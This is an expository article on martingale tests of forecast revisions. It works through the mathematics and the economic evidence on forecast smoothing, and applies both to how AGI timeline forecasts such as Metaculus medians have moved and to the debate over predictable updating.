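# Martingale tests of forecast revisions, applied to AI timelines and AI capabilities

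## Why a good forecast should not move predictably

Martingale tests are statistical checks on how forecasters revise their forecasts. If a person forecasts the same event several times and uses all her information each time, nobody with only that information can expect her next forecast to be higher or lower, on average, than her current one. Her forecasts then form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value, given everything known so far, equals its present value. Economists have run these tests on economic and oil-price forecasts since the 1980s, and the same tests apply to forecasts about artificial intelligence.

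In 2020, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from hundreds of people, put artificial general intelligence (AGI) about 50 years away. AGI is roughly an AI that can do what people can do, though each forecast question has its own definition. By February 2026, their median date, the date by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of having arrived, was 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. While the dates were still getting earlier, some observers said the forecasters should have seen the change coming, because anyone who expects to believe in an earlier date next year has a reason to believe in it today. This complaint has a sound mathematical basis, but the mathematics supports a narrower claim than the popular version.

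### Forecasts, revisions and errors

A forecast is a number someone states on a known date about an outcome nobody knows yet. It may be a probability (30% that AGI arrives by 2030) or a quantity (a score of 80% on some benchmark). A revision is the change from one forecast to the next forecast of the same outcome. The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so it becomes known only when the question resolves. For a yes-or-no question, the outcome counts as 100% if the event happens and 0% if it doesn't. If someone forecasts 40%, then 60%, and the event happens, her revision is +20 points and her errors are +60 and +40 points.

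That definition requires every forecast to be of the same thing. A forecaster who states each January the chance of AGI by 2030 is making fixed-event forecasts, meaning repeated forecasts of the same outcome. If she instead states each January the chance of AGI within ten years, the deadline moves back a year each time, so the difference between two of her answers reflects the new deadline as well as any change in her views. *Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1985) calls the first kind of forecast "fixed-horizon" and the second "rolling-horizon". The term "fixed-event" appears in later work such as *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997).

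If the series ends with the outcome itself, the error of any forecast is the sum of all later revisions. In the example above, the first error of 60 points is the revision of 20 plus the final jump of 40. Nobody can yet compute the error for an unresolved question like AGI, but the revisions so far are on record.

### The derivation

The one technical idea needed is conditional expectation. Call the outcome X, and call everything the forecaster knows today I₀. The conditional expectation E(X | I₀) is the average of the values X might take, where she weights each value by the probability she gives it in light of what she knows. For a yes-or-no event that average is simply her probability, since 30% × 1 + 70% × 0 = 30%. (A median date is not an average of this kind, so the derivation does not carry over to it directly.)

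The law of iterated expectations says that an average of averages, properly weighted, is the overall average. The mean height in a school is the mean of the class means, provided each class counts in proportion to its size. Here the "classes" are the different things the forecaster might learn by tomorrow. Write I₁ for everything she will know tomorrow, which includes everything she knows today. Then:

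1. Today's forecast is F₀ = E(X | I₀).
2. Tomorrow's forecast will be F₁ = E(X | I₁).
3. Today's expectation of tomorrow's forecast is E(F₁ | I₀) = E(E(X | I₁) | I₀), which by the law of iterated expectations equals E(X | I₀), which is F₀.
4. So E(F₁ − F₀ | I₀) = 0: the expected revision is zero.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) gives the same result for a hypothesis H and a single observation E: P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E). The left side is the present probability of H, and the right side is the average of its two possible later values. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody can plan an inquiry that will, on average, make them more confident of a given claim. If some result would raise their confidence, its absence must lower it.

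Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 40% chance and is waiting for a report. Good news would raise her forecast to 60%, bad news would lower it to 20%, and she thinks the two are equally likely. The average of her possible later forecasts is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%, the same as her current forecast. She knows her forecast will change by 20 points, but she can't predict the direction.

Now suppose she thinks the chance of good news is three in four. Her average forecast after the report becomes 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%, so if she stands by these numbers, her forecast today should be 50%, not 40%. She could keep the 40% if she decided that good news was only an even chance, or that good news, being likely, would raise her forecast only to about 47%. She couldn't keep it by lowering her forecast further on bad news, because that forecast would have to be −20%, which is impossible.

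People do make this mistake. In his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagined someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a future model, will be "scary smart". Beforehand, she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% if the model is that good and 10% if it isn't, so her overall estimate is 18%. When the model arrives and is that good, she raises her estimate to 50%. Had she foreseen that reaction and trusted it, her estimate would have been 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42% from the start.

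The inconsistency can cost her money. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if there is a catastrophe. Before seeing the model, she thinks the ticket would be worth $20 if the model turns out scary smart, so she would agree to sell it for $30 in that case. If the model does turn out scary smart, she will value the ticket at $50 but still have to sell it for $30.

Carlsmith found a similar fault in his own report. He had estimated a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant AI systems would exist by then. Those numbers implied that if such systems did exist, he would on average put the chance of catastrophe at only about 8%. On reflection, he expected to be much more worried than that, so the 5% was too low.

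### Direction and size

A Bayesian, someone who revises probabilities by Bayes's rule (the standard formula for learning from evidence), can sometimes predict which direction she will update. The rule is therefore wrong as it is commonly worded, for example in FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), a comparison of researchers' changing AGI dates: "Good Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict which direction they will update." Abram Demski's *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019) gives the case of someone who already mostly believes a universal law. Each day without a counterexample should raise her confidence a little, and she expects most days to pass without one, so she can be very confident of a rise. This likely small rise is balanced by the small chance of a counterexample, which would reduce her confidence to zero.

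The same thing happens in much less extreme cases. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives the example of a forecaster who starts at 50% and receives a series of signals, each of which is right three times in four. One favourable signal takes her to 75%. A second would take her to 90%, a rise of 15 points, while an unfavourable one would take her back to 50%, a fall of 25. At 75%, she gives the next signal a 5/8 chance of being favourable, so she thinks a rise is more likely than a fall, but her expected revision is still 5/8 × 15 − 3/8 × 25 = 0.

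Counting rises and falls therefore cannot prove that a forecaster is updating badly. A string of small moves in one direction is ordinary for someone who leans the right way and keeps getting mild confirmation. But if she expects those moves in advance, she must also see a chance of a larger reversal that offsets them.

A forecaster should also never give more than a 1-in-x chance that her probability will later rise x-fold, as Carlsmith notes. Suppose she is at 10% and thinks it 60% likely that she will reach 20%. Even if she fell to zero in every other case, her later forecasts would average 12%, which is more than the 10% she started from. Now suppose a forecaster gave AGI by 2033 a 5% chance in 2020 and gives it 50% today. A good forecaster could have made that move, but in 2020 she should have thought it at most 10% likely that she would ever reach 50%.

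### Accuracy, calibration and unpredictable revisions

People tend to confuse three good qualities in a forecaster. She is accurate if her forecasts are close to the outcomes. She is calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities. Her revisions are unpredictable if the next revision averages zero, given what was known when she made each forecast.

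Augenblick and Rabin use the event that two fair coins, tossed one after the other, both come up heads. Suppose Ruth, Owen and Nadia each start with a forecast of 25%. Ruth watches the first toss and correctly moves to 50% after heads or 0% after tails. Owen doesn't watch and stays at 25%. Nadia watches but moves only half as far as Ruth. The table shows their forecasts after the first toss. The average squared error counts the outcome as 1 if both coins come up heads and 0 otherwise, and lower is better. The last column gives the average size of the next revision, when the second toss determines the outcome.

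| | Forecast after heads / tails | Calibrated? | Average squared error | Average next revision after heads / tails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth | 50% / 0% | Yes | 0.125 | 0 / 0 |
| Nadia | 37.5% / 12.5% | No | 0.141 | +12.5 / −12.5 points |
| Owen | 25% / 25% | Yes | 0.188 | +25 / −25 points |

Owen is perfectly calibrated but the least accurate of the three. Whether his next revision is predictable depends on what the predictor knows. Ruth can predict it easily because she saw the first coin, but someone who has only Owen's past forecasts can't, because those are 25% whatever happened.

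Nadia is more accurate than Owen, since using half of a useful fact is better than using none of it, but her revisions are predictable. Each one tends to be followed by another in the same direction. This is underreaction, which means moving a forecast less than the evidence warrants, and critics of the AGI forecasters had this pattern in mind.

Calibration on every date does not guarantee unpredictable revisions either. A fourth forecaster, Karl, sees both coins but remembers only the latest one. After each toss he says 50% if the coin landed heads and 0% if it landed tails. He is calibrated on both dates, because the event happens half the time when he says 50% and never when he says 0%. Yet his revisions are easy to predict, because his second forecast averages 25% whatever his first was. On average he moves down from 50% and up from 0%.

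Conversely, if every revision averages zero, including the final jump to the outcome, then the forecaster is calibrated, because her error is the sum of those revisions. Revisions made before the outcome is known don't guarantee this. Suppose someone copied an excellent forecaster's probability of AGI by 2040 and always added ten percentage points. Her revisions would be identical to the excellent forecaster's until the question resolved, but her forecasts would be ten points too high. For AGI questions, which are all still open, revisions can therefore show that a forecaster's probabilities move predictably, but they are poor evidence of whether those probabilities are too high or too low.

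### Whose expectation is zero

Every expectation in the derivation uses the forecaster's own probabilities. Francetich and Kreps's *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* includes an example in which Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that a die is loaded. The loaded die shows a five one time in five, and a fair die shows it one time in six. If she rolls a five, her probability that the die is loaded rises to 2/17, about 11.8%. Any other roll lowers it to 8/83, about 9.6%. She gives a five a 17% chance, so she expects her later probability to average exactly 10%. A bystander who knows that the die is loaded gives a five a 20% chance, so he expects Alice's probability to rise slightly, to an average of about 10.06%, even though she has made no mistake.

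A researcher who tests old forecasts compares the revisions with what actually happened, not with what the forecaster thought might happen. Molavi (2021) points out in *Tests of Bayesian Rationality* that a martingale test is a valid test of the forecaster's reasoning only if we also assume that the forecaster's beliefs about how the evidence arises match the process that produces it.

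## Nordhaus's test for correlated revisions

Testing whether a forecaster's revisions are predictable requires choosing what to predict them from. The most demanding standard, strong efficiency, requires that nothing the forecaster knew at the time helps to predict her later revisions or her error. Nobody can check that in practice. Scheier (2014), in *Prognoserevisionen bei Konjunkturprognosen*, a study of growth forecasts, points out that far too many facts might be relevant and that outsiders seldom know how a forecaster arrived at her forecast.

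The economist William Nordhaus proposed a standard that outsiders can check. Because a forecaster knows her own past forecasts, the 1987 version of *Forecasting Efficiency* defines weak efficiency as the condition that her revisions and errors are uncorrelated with her own past revisions. A forecaster who fails this test has not made full use of information she already had, but passing doesn't show that she used any other information. Owen, for example, passes easily even though he never looked at the coins.

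### Errors and revisions

Weak efficiency consists of a condition on errors and a condition on revisions. The error condition is that a forecaster's error should be uncorrelated with every revision she has made so far. Suppose that when she raises her growth forecast, growth exceeds the new forecast by half the size of the revision on average. If she has just raised her forecast from 2% to 2.4%, her record implies that expected growth is 2.6%, so an efficient forecaster in her position would forecast 2.6%.

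The revision condition is that each revision should be uncorrelated with all earlier ones. It follows from the error condition, because the error of a forecast is the sum of all later revisions. *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts* (Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates, 2003) derives it by working backwards from the outcome. Suppose a forecaster issues forecasts every month until December, and the government publishes the outcome in January. The error of her December forecast is the final jump to the outcome, and under the error condition earlier revisions can't predict it. The error of her November forecast is the December revision plus the same jump. Earlier revisions can't predict this sum or the jump, so they can't predict the December revision either. The same reasoning applies to October, September and so on.

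Conversely, if past revisions can't predict any later revision, they can't predict the sum of those revisions, which is the forecast error. Researchers can test only the revision condition on questions that are still open, such as those about AGI.

### The regression

The usual test is a regression of each revision on the one before:

r(t) = a + b·r(t−1) + e

Here r(t) is the current revision, r(t−1) is the previous revision of the same forecast, and e is the part of r(t) that the other terms don't explain. The regression finds the values of a and b that best fit the data. For an efficient forecaster, both estimates should differ from zero only by chance.

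The slope, b, measures serial correlation, the tendency of a revision to resemble the one before it. If b is 0.4, the revision after a +10 point revision averages 4 points more than it would have after no revision. A positive slope means that revisions tend to continue in the same direction, as underreaction would produce. If the slope is negative, forecasters tend to take back part of each revision, as they would if they had overreacted.

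The intercept, a, is the average revision that follows a revision of zero. If the intercept isn't zero, the forecasts drift in one direction whatever the last revision was. In a short series, a few similar pieces of news can produce a drift by chance.

An intercept means even less when the dependent variable is the forecast error rather than the revision. Suppose a shock in November pushes up December's inflation. Every forecast of that figure from the previous two years will then be too low, but the 23 or so errors all come from one surprise. Bakhshi and colleagues conclude that a nonzero intercept in the errors for a single event is no evidence of irrationality. They put more weight on a bias that recurs across events. In their data, forecasts were mostly too high for six of the seven UK inflation figures.

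Two simpler tests are to check whether the average revision is zero and to count how many revisions went up. They can give quite different answers from the slope. The table shows eight revisions, in percentage points, by each of three imaginary forecasters.

| | Revisions | Average | Upward | Slope b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ingrid | −4, −4, −2, −2, −4, −4, −2, −2 | −3 | 0 of 8 | 0.17 |
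| Tomas | +4, +4, +4, +4, −4, −4, −4, −4 | 0 | 4 of 8 | 0.75 |
| Priya | +1, +1, +1, −7, +1, +1, +1, +1 | 0 | 7 of 8 | −0.17 |

Ingrid's forecasts fall every time, yet her slope is close to zero. The slope only measures whether a revision that is large for her tends to follow another large one, while the intercept of −2.3 captures the steady fall. Without an intercept in the regression, her slope would be 0.84. Tomas has no drift and equal numbers of rises and falls, so only the slope detects his long runs. Priya's count of rises and falls looks suspicious, but her one fall cancels all her rises, as it should for someone who keeps getting mild confirmation and occasionally gets a shock. A long run of revisions in one direction, like the one in AGI dates, therefore shows up mainly in the average and the intercept, and the slope can be zero throughout.

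Real forecasts can look like Tomas's. Isengildina, Irwin and Good (2004), in *Are Revisions to USDA Crop Production Forecasts Smoothed?*, studied the US Department of Agriculture's forecasts of 33 corn and soybean harvests. The department publishes a first forecast in August, revises it monthly until November and gives a final figure in January. The average revision differed significantly from zero in only two of the eight combinations of crop and month. But the slopes were all positive, from 0.25 to 0.79 for corn and from 0.08 to 0.32 for soybeans. At the highest slope, a 1% rise in the October corn forecast predicted a further rise of 0.79% in November.

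The same study also compared the directions of consecutive revisions. An upward revision to the corn forecast was followed by another 79% of the time, and a downward revision by another only 57% of the time. The test compares these rates with 50%. That benchmark is reasonable for harvests, where good and bad surprises are about equally common and equally large, but it would be wrong for Priya, whose rises are followed by another rise five times out of six.

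Weak efficiency covers all past revisions, not only the latest, so Isengildina and colleagues also compared the sum of later revisions with the sum of earlier ones. If the department raised its corn forecast by 10% in September, it raised it by about another 4% over the rest of the season. They found no significant effect for soybeans over that longer span.

They also estimated how much the slow revisions added to the forecast errors. To remove the pattern, the October corn revision would have had to be 1.92 times as large. Scaling up all the revisions in this way would have reduced the typical error by about 13% for corn and 3% for soybeans. Those are upper limits, because the department couldn't have known the right multipliers in advance.

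### Fifty of fifty-one tests

Nordhaus tested forecasts of the macroeconomy, energy consumption and oil prices. If the forecasters had been efficient, roughly half of the correlations should have been negative, but fifty of fifty-one were positive. The tests were probably not independent, since one recession or oil shock can move many forecasts at once. Even if they held no more information than ten independent tests, though, ten positives out of ten would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times. The count is strong evidence that these forecasters' revisions tended to be followed by others in the same direction, but it doesn't measure how strong this tendency was.

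*Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984) had earlier found similar evidence. It examined about 1,200 revisions, made between 1978 and 1982, to the forecasts of four major forecasters and to the consensus forecast. Forecasters incorporated news slowly, and the pattern suggested that they disliked large, rapid changes.

*Analyzing Fixed-event Forecast Revisions* (Franses, Chang and McAleer, 2011) collects slopes from several later studies. Two used the "consensus" forecast, which is the average of many forecasters' predictions. For economic growth, one found an average slope of 0.31 across twelve countries, and the other found 0.33 across eighteen. For inflation, the twelve-country study found an average slope of 0.16.

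Scheier ran the regression separately for each month of the forecasting cycle, using consensus growth forecasts for the G7 countries from 1991 to 2012. Each regression used 154 observations (22 years in seven countries). The slope was close to zero in the first months, nearly two years before the end of the year being forecast. It rose above 0.4 in the following September, peaked at 0.8 in December and then declined, though it stayed significantly positive. The average slope was 0.4.

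Scheier found that the forecasts were less accurate when the revisions were efficient, the opposite of what Scheier had set out to confirm. In the early months, when the slope was near zero, the average error was almost 1.5 percentage points and hardly improved from month to month, so a slope of zero is not a sign of skill. Scheier suggests that forecasters who know nothing yet make aimless changes, which are uncorrelated.

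Other results don't fit Nordhaus's pattern. For one British institute's forecasts, Clements's estimates averaged −0.41 for growth and −0.23 for inflation, so its revisions tended to reverse. Bakhshi and colleagues got a slope of −0.06, too small to distinguish from zero, for average inflation forecasts from a monthly survey of about 70 fund managers. The evidence for positive correlation is strongest for consensus forecasts of growth. Part of that correlation comes from averaging, since Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues (2013) found in *Information Rigidities in Economic Growth Forecasts* that average forecasts in 36 economies adjusted much more slowly than individual ones.

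### Why forecasters smooth

Economists call positively correlated revisions forecast smoothing. The forecaster spreads the change that the evidence warrants over several revisions instead of making it all at once. As Isengildina and colleagues recount, Nordhaus argued that bureaucratic organisations may smooth on purpose because efficient forecasts would jump around too much, and other economists have added that stable forecasts protect a forecaster's credibility. A forecaster who makes a large correction also has to explain it to the people who relied on the old number.

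People who trade on the crop forecasts thought the department behaved this way. In September 1999, some private estimates of the corn harvest were as much as 400 million bushels below the department's August forecast, but a market advisory service told its clients that few people expected the department to lower its forecast by more than 200 million.

A forecaster may also smooth unintentionally. Scheier quotes a psychological explanation, that "we tend to break the good or bad news to ourselves slowly". News may also be expensive to collect or hard to interpret, so that forecasters rely on their old numbers for longer. Isengildina and her co-authors came to a similar explanation for crop forecasts in the 2006 version of their study, where they traced some of the smoothing to farmers, who were too cautious when they reported the yields they expected.

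Suppose new evidence warrants raising a growth forecast from 2% to 3%, but the forecaster adjusts slowly, each month giving 60% weight to the evidence and 40% to her previous forecast. She moves to 2.6%, then 2.84%, then about 2.94%. Each revision is 0.4 times the one before, so the slope in the regression is 0.4, the weight on her old forecast. Goyal and Adjemian (2021) interpret the slope this way in *Information Rigidities in USDA forecasts*, and estimate that the weight on old information in USDA crop production forecasts was 20% to 50%, depending on the time of year.

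They also stress that the regression alone can't show why forecasters smooth their revisions. A forecaster who revises too little to protect her reputation can have the same slope as one who is waiting for better data. They then used a different test, which relates errors to revisions, and found no significant evidence of deliberate smoothing in the crop forecasts. They concluded that costly or noisy data were the more likely cause. The cause matters because better satellites would help if the data are poor, but not if forecasters are protecting their reputations.

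Franses and colleagues are even more sceptical about inferring motives from slopes. They treat a published forecast as the output of a statistical model plus the forecaster's intuition, and show that many combinations of the two give the same slope. A positive slope could mean that the forecaster plays down today's news, or that she sees a trend in last month's news that isn't there. To distinguish these, a researcher would have to reconstruct what the model alone would have predicted. That is feasible for GDP, which has a long statistical record, but it is hard to see how anyone would do it for the arrival of AGI.

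### Short series

All the studies above used many revisions. With n revisions and no true correlation, the standard error of the estimated correlation, meaning its typical chance variation, is roughly 1/√n. This formula matches the standard errors in Franses (2019), *Professional Forecasters and January*, which uses 288 months of growth forecasts for each of ten countries. The paper reports a standard error of 0.059 for all ten, and 1/√288 is also 0.059 to three decimals.

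With eight revisions, the standard error is 1/√8, or about 0.35. An estimated correlation of 0.5 would mean serious smoothing if it were real, but it is only 1.4 standard errors from zero, and chance alone would produce an estimate at least that far from zero about one time in six. Researchers usually call an estimate significant if it is at least about two standard errors from zero. A correlation of 0.5 meets that threshold with 16 revisions, 0.3 needs about 45, and 0.1 needs 400. Detecting these correlations reliably would take even more revisions, because when the true correlation is exactly at the threshold, the estimate falls below it in about half of all samples.

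Short series also bias the estimate downwards, because the regression estimates the average revision from the same few numbers. With eight revisions, the estimates average about −0.13 when there is no true correlation, and only around 0.2 when the true correlation is 0.5. So finding no positive correlation in eight revisions of an AGI forecast is very weak evidence that the forecaster was updating well. Bakhshi and colleagues had between 17 and 23 observations for each inflation figure, but still called the separate results "suggestive rather than conclusive".

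The standard remedy is to pool several events, as Clements proposed. Isengildina and colleagues did this by matching the same months across 33 harvests, which gave them 33 pairs of revisions for each pair of months instead of one. Another test, by Augenblick and Rabin, applies to probability forecasts and compares how far a forecast moves with how much uncertainty its movements remove.

Pooling adds less information than it seems to when the same news affects several events. Bakhshi and colleagues give the example of a fall in the exchange rate, which leads a forecaster to raise her inflation forecasts for both this year and next. When they allowed for this, the standard error of their pooled slope rose from 0.09 to 0.13, as if they had lost about half their data. This version of the test did not reject efficiency, although their other versions had. Questions about AGI by 2030, 2035 and 2040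 have the same problem, because a single impressive model can move all three forecasts on the same day.

### Overlaps, gaps and changing targets

Overlapping periods create correlation even when forecasts are efficient. If someone forecasts inflation twelve months ahead every month, two consecutive forecasts share eleven months of future shocks, so their errors will be similar however good the forecaster is. Revisions of a fixed-event forecast avoid this because each one covers a separate period. But a researcher can accidentally reintroduce the overlap by measuring three-month changes every month. Consecutive changes then share two months of news, and their correlation will be about 0.67 even if the forecaster is efficient.

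Uneven gaps between forecasts cause different problems. A revision after a year usually reflects far more news than a revision after a week. An efficient forecaster's revisions still average zero, but the few large ones dominate the estimated slope, and the 1/√n rule no longer holds. For a forecaster who smooths, the slope itself depends on the gap, so a slope estimated from a mixture of gaps has no clear meaning. The forecaster who gives 40% weight to her old forecast each month will have almost caught up after a year, so her yearly revisions would show much less correlation than her monthly ones.

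Filling the gaps with estimates is worse. Suppose a forecaster said 30% in January and 42% in July, and a researcher draws a straight line between the two. The interpolation creates six identical monthly revisions of +2 points that the forecaster never reported.

The most damaging mistake is to include changes that aren't revisions. The forecasts in Franses's study were always for "next year", so the target moved forward a year each January. When he included the January changes, the slopes for all thirteen countries and regions were close to zero or negative, and the forecasts looked efficient. When he dropped them, every slope was positive, between 0.08 and 0.21. The February figures were still affected, because the change before each of them was January's. Once he gave both months their own slopes, the slopes for the other ten months ranged from 0.30 to 0.83.

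## Which forecast numbers should be martingales, and which should not

In April 2022, the Metaculus date for "weakly general" AI fell from the 2040s to 2033 within about a week. The question was when a single system would be able to do several hard tasks, such as passing a Turing test, scoring well on the SAT and playing video games. *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), an issue of Scott Alexander's forecasting newsletter, noted that the fall coincided with three advances in AI, including the image generator DALL-E 2 and the language model PaLM.

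Yudkowsky thought the forecasters should have made this revision much sooner. He wrote that a slightly better Bayesian makes the same update six years before others and then has to watch them "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions", while his own beliefs take "a random epistemic walk like a sane person with self-respect". When the forecast date moved earlier again in May, after DeepMind presented an AI system called Gato, he said he "didn't update off this".

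### What Yudkowsky meant

Yudkowsky's remark about a random walk is too strong if taken literally. His own *Conservation of Expected Evidence* requires only that the expected revision be zero. Carlsmith, without naming Yudkowsky, complained that the line about sane people left out the words "in expectation", and worried that readers would think themselves insane for updating in a predictable direction.

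Readers also disagree about how general the charge was. Its wording covers all updating, but a forecast about AI prompted it. Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, objected that Yudkowsky mocked people who submit their forecasts for scoring, while he published none that anyone could score. In a comment on that essay, Yudkowsky said both remarks were about Metaculus's AI dates. Another commenter, Zack M. Davis, took the "six years" to refer to 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a Go champion. On Davis's reading, Yudkowsky concluded then that deep learning works, and the forecasters did not conclude this until they saw the models of 2022.

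Read that way, the charge is underreaction on a single subject, which could well be true even though the general claim is false. But Yudkowsky's own evidence for it was thin. He took credit for having implied in April that the date would soon fall again, and a commenter called artifex replied that the date moved around so much that this was an easy prediction. Artifex gave an 80% chance that the date for general AI would fall by five years at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would rise by five years at some point in the same period. Both happened, as the date went from June 2036 at one point in July 2022 to July 2043 in September, and was March 2038 some time later. These figures also count against the argument of another commenter, MondSemmel, who defended Yudkowsky by saying that the AI dates kept getting earlier, when a random walk would sometimes have made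 them later.

### Skewed revisions

Gregory Lewis answered the general version of the charge in *Rational predictions often update predictably* (May 2022). His first premise is that the martingale condition restricts only the average of later forecasts.

In a symmetric random walk, each step must also be as likely to go up as down. Probabilities can't keep meeting this condition with steps of a fixed size, because a forecast of 97% can fall by five points but can't rise by five. So a good forecaster's probabilities form a martingale, but usually not a symmetric random walk.

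Lewis's next premise is that a forecaster's possible revisions are usually skewed, with likely small moves in one direction and unlikely large ones in the other. He argues that this happens whenever a forecaster's probability isn't 50% and the forecaster expects to learn more.

Lewis's example is the French presidential election of 2022. In January, Emmanuel Macron was a 60% favourite. Whatever made him the favourite would probably also produce good news for him in the following weeks, so a forecaster should have thought it more likely than not that her probability would rise. In the example, good news would raise her forecast to 63% and bad news would lower it to 54%. These average 60% if good news has a two-in-three chance.

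This part of Lewis's argument often holds, but not always. Carlsmith describes a case, from the researcher Katja Grace, in which someone will probably revise towards the less likely outcome. A woman in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so she puts her chance of dying at 8%. A mile on, there will be a sign if the river is safe. She is 80% sure that she will see no sign and that her probability of dying will rise to 10%, but she still expects to survive. Similarly, someone who thinks AGI is likely but probably harmless will probably become somewhat more worried for a while.

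Lewis concludes from these premises that steady updating in one direction is an unreliable sign of irrationality. He accepts that some forecasters update too slowly, and suggests using calibration to find them. A slow forecaster may start out well calibrated on a set of questions and become increasingly underconfident in later forecasts, so that events she puts at 80% happen far more than 80% of the time. This check needs many resolved questions. Alexander, who had also been puzzled by steady updating, linked to the essay in *Mantic Monday 6/14/22* (2022) as a correction of "something I got wrong".

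Lewis also doubts that a crowd moving towards someone's forecasts proves that person has superior skill. Suppose a well-calibrated crowd puts ten events at 90%, and one person puts all ten at 99%. If nine of them happen, the crowd will have moved towards her on those nine. This makes her look like the better forecaster, but her average squared error is higher, at 0.098 compared with the crowd's 0.090.

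The argument is sound, but skew can only explain why most revisions go in one direction. Across many independent questions, the rare large revisions in the other direction should cancel the small ones, so skew cannot explain an average revision that stays above or below zero.

### A ten-sided die

The clearest case of skew is a question with a deadline. Suppose someone rolls a ten-sided die, numbered 0 to 9, once a day for ten days, and the question is whether a 0 will appear. The probability of at least one 0 in n rolls is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65% for ten rolls. As long as no 0 has appeared, a perfect forecaster's probabilities are as follows.

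| Rolls so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of a 0 by day ten | 65% | 61% | 57% | 52% | 47% | 41% | 34% | 27% | 19% | 10% | 0% |

Before the first roll, the forecaster is 90% sure that her probability will fall by 3.9 points. Otherwise, it will rise by 34.9 points to 100%. Since 0.9 × 3.9 and 0.1 × 34.9 are both about 3.5, the expected revision is zero. It is also zero on every later day.

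Ten falls in a row have a 35% chance, so they would not be unusual. But each fall is the previous one divided by 0.9, so the regression from the previous section would estimate a slope of 1.11, higher than any of the slopes for crop or growth forecasts. A tester who saw only this series would diagnose extreme smoothing, even though the forecaster had done everything right.

Testing only series in which the 0 never came up is a mistake. Over many games, including those where a 0 came up, the large upward jumps would follow small falls often enough to bring the slope back to zero. A fair test therefore has to include the questions where the event happened, with their final jump to 100%.

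The available record covers only years in which AGI did not arrive, so the probability of AGI by any fixed year should drift down slightly. If a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 1% chance of arriving this year, a year without AGI lowers her 20% by 0.8 percentage points on average, so the passage of time can't explain a rise in her probability.

### Average dates

The same die can illustrate forecasts of a date. Suppose it is rolled once a day until a 0 appears, and the forecaster states the average day on which that will happen. Before the first roll, her forecast is day 10. If the first roll isn't a 0, she still expects to need ten more rolls on average, so her forecast becomes day 11. If it is a 0, her forecast becomes day 1. The expected value of her next forecast is 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 1 = 10, so her average date is a martingale, even though it moves later nine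 times out of ten.

Passing time alone also pushes forecast AGI dates later, because each year without AGI rules out an early arrival and makes the average of the remaining possible dates later. This effect makes it harder to explain why forecast dates have mostly moved earlier since 2020.

Another kind of skew can explain repeated moves toward earlier dates. As Lewis notes, many quantities have a floor but no ceiling. AGI can't have arrived ten years ago, but it might take centuries, so the possible dates have a long right tail. Suppose a forecaster sees an 80% chance that AI progress will continue, which would make her average date 2040, and a 20% chance that it will stall, which would make it 2090. Her average today is 2050. When she learns which is true, she will probably move ten years earlier, but she might move forty years later. If the good news keeps coming, her dates can fall repeatedly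 without any fault in her reasoning, as long as she saw a real chance each time of a much larger move the other way.

That defence is almost too easy to make, because a remote enough tail can excuse almost any fall in an average date. A forecaster whose average date is 50 years away could be 99% sure that a report will cut it to 25 years, provided there is a 1% chance that the report will raise it to 2,525 years. The limit from the first section, at most a 1-in-x chance of an x-fold rise, doesn't restrict falls.

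The average arrival date for AGI usually doesn't exist. *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline* points out that it is infinite or undefined if there is any chance that AGI never arrives, perhaps because of a catastrophe or a permanent ban. One remedy is to average only over the cases where AGI arrives, but that conditional average isn't a martingale.

For example, suppose a forecaster is split evenly between two theories. One implies that AGI will arrive in 2035. The other gives it a 20% chance of arriving in 2095 and an 80% chance of never arriving. She therefore gives 2035 a probability of 50% and 2095 a probability of 10%, so her average arrival date, given that AGI arrives, is 2045. If she is about to learn which theory is true, this average will become 2035 or 2095 with equal probability. Its expected next value is 2065, so she can predict that it will move 20 years later on average.

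### Median dates

Most published AGI dates are medians, including those from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold. A median exists as long as AGI has at least a 50% chance of arriving eventually, so it avoids the infinite-average problem. But a median can move predictably even when the forecaster makes no mistake.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving in 2035 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2095. Her average date is 0.6 × 2035 + 0.4 × 2095 = 2059. Her median date is 2035, because she gives AGI more than a 50% chance of arriving by then. She is waiting for a study that will point to one of the two years and has a 70% chance of pointing to the right one.

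The study points to 2035 with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%. In that case, Bayes's rule raises her probability of 2035 to 0.42/0.54, or about 78%. With probability 46% it points to 2095, and her probability of 2035 falls to 0.18/0.46, or about 39%. The table shows how each result would change three numbers she might publish.

| | Now | Study points to 2035 | Study points to 2095 | Expected next value |
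| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average date | 2059 | 2048.3 | 2071.5 | 2059 |
| Median date | 2035 | 2035 | 2095 | 2062.6 |
| Probability of AGI by 2040 | 60% | 77.8% | 39.1% | 60% |

The average date and the probability are martingales, but the median date is not. It will either stay where it is or jump 60 years later, for an expected shift of 27.6 years. She can foresee this, but she has no reason to change the median today, because it is still the date by which she gives AGI a 50% chance.

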